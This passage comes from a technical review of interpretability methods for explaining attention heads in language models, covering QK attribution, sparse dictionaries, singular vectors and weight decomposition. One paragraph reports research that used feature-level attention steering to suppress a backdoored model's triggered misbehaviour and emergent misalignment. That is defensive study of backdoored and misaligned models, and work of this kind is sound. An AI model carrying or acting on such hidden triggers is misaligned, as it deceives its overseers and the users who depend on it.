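QK attribution explains one text at a time. To describe a head in general, Friedman and colleagues turn pairs of features into rules. For example, an output feature for the word "then" becomes active if "If" appeared earlier and the current token is "then". To find candidate rules, they take the 100 key features that most increase an output feature and the 100 query features that attend most to each, then rank these 10,000 pairs. About 100 rules described most features in GPT-2 small fairly well, but the rules did worse in later layers. The test was also easy, because it compared the texts that activated each feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all.

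Rules of this kind assume that the features that attract attention are also the ones the head copies. Friedman and colleagues give a counterexample, a head that attends to the previous token because of its position but whose output depends on whether that token is an adjective. They also found that many rules have a distractor, a key feature that attracts even more attention and suppresses the output. People who look only at examples where a feature is active will usually miss distractors.

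*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* finds candidate features from the model's weights, without using any text. Besides query specialists, it identifies key hubs, which are features that receive a large share of the simulated attention from their ten strongest queries. Removing a key hub changed the attention its token received more than removing a matched control did, with median ratios between 9 and 37. In Gemma-2, the number of specialised features rose and fell every two layers, matching the model's alternation between local and full attention. An ordinary dictionary therefore already reflects a good deal of how attention works, even though it isn't trained for any particular head.

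*Feature-Resolved Attention* (Manning-Coe, Aljaafari et al., 2026) splits attention into contributions from individual features and uses them for steering. In a small model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger, the method suppressed the behavior completely, and in 20% of cases the model produced its original text word for word. In models with emergent misalignment, which behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples, intervening on queries and keys gave nearly 40% more control over the misbehavior than conventional steering. These results are promising for feature-level control of attention, but they don't include a comparison with a dictionary trained on a head's metric.

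### Finding query-key directions without an autoencoder

The contrastive covariances of Lee and colleagues, which need a named concept but no dictionary, also give a simple form of attribution. For the heads that find which box contains an object, they split each query into a part for the order of the boxes, a part for the object's identity and a remainder:

$$q = q_{\mathrm{order}} + q_{\mathrm{identity}} + q_{\perp}$$

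Multiplying each part by a key gives its contribution to the score, and the remainder plays the same role as the error in QK attribution. If the subspaces overlap, the contributions depend on the order in which you remove the parts.

Lee and colleagues also tested the method on small attention heads trained on artificial data. It recovered the correct number of dimensions for each variable when the head had enough dimensions for all the variables, but not when they had to share dimensions. The heads also split some variables into several independent parts, so a nine-dimensional subspace in a language model may contain several features that a person has grouped under one name.

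The singular vectors of $\Omega$ require neither a concept nor training. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* gives a theoretical reason to expect them to be meaningful. In its simplest case, a head should attend exactly when feature $x_1$ is in the query token and $y_1$ is in the key token. After training, $\Omega$ then has a single pair of singular vectors, proportional to

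$$\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how the features on each side are spread over the space. If the spread is equal in all directions, the singular vectors point exactly along the features. In simulations with a spread as uneven as in GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity stayed above 0.75.

The one to four singular vectors that typically account for a head's relative attention in Pythia-160M are therefore plausible features, but the paper did not compare them with known features in real models. A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 pairs of singular vectors, and the pairs must be perpendicular to one another. In simulations with more features than pairs, some features had to share a pair. A larger dictionary could in principle represent them separately.

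Parameter decomposition looks for meaningful parts of the weights themselves. In an induction head of GPT-2 small, *Weights Read and Write Features* found a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names. Removing the pair from the weights suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. The paper also traced how this head and another, which detects repeated names, feed a third that helps the model avoid repeating the wrong name. The components were coarse here too, and none was specific to tokens that follow "John".

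*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* approximates a weight matrix $W$ by a product of two sparse matrices, $AB$, chosen to minimise $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2$ over a sample of inputs $h$. This loss also measures error after a projection, but the method approximates the weights and keeps the inputs exact. It matched the accuracy of trained replacements with less than 1% of their data. Those comparisons used multilayer perceptrons, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would isolate what a query matrix reads.

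### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how much of the model the explanation has to cover.

| Research question | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|
| Why did a head attend to this token in this text? | Ordinary dictionary with QK attribution |
| Which earlier layers wrote a feature, and what else reads it? | Ordinary dictionary |
| What does one head respond to across many texts, in as few features as possible? | Weighted loss with a ridge term |
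| Why do a few related heads attend where they do, when error terms dominate their scores? | Ordinary dictionary, briefly fine-tuned on those heads |
| Does a head use a concept I can already name? | Contrastive covariances |
| Roughly how many directions does a head use on this text? | Singular vectors |
| Which parts of the weights produce an attention pattern? | Parameter decomposition |
| How can I change one head and disturb little else? | Any dictionary that describes the head well, with edits made inside the head |

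When a suitable ordinary dictionary exists, it makes sense to start with QK attribution, even before training a new one. The useful measure is how much of the gap between the attended token's score and the closest competing scores comes from reconstruction error, because raw scores include terms that cancel in the softmax. If errors account for 5% of the gap, a weighted loss can improve little. If they account for 40%, a larger ordinary dictionary or more active features are worth trying first, because both help every head and keep the columns usable elsewhere.

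If a few heads still have large errors while the rest of the layer is well described, the next step is to fine-tune the dictionary. The loss should still include the ordinary squared error, and the original dictionary should remain available for tracing features and checking for merged concepts.

Training a weighted dictionary from scratch makes most sense when studying one head in depth, if a short list of features per token matters more than being able to reuse the dictionary. Even then, it is safest to multiply the dictionary's columns by the head's matrices before interpreting them.
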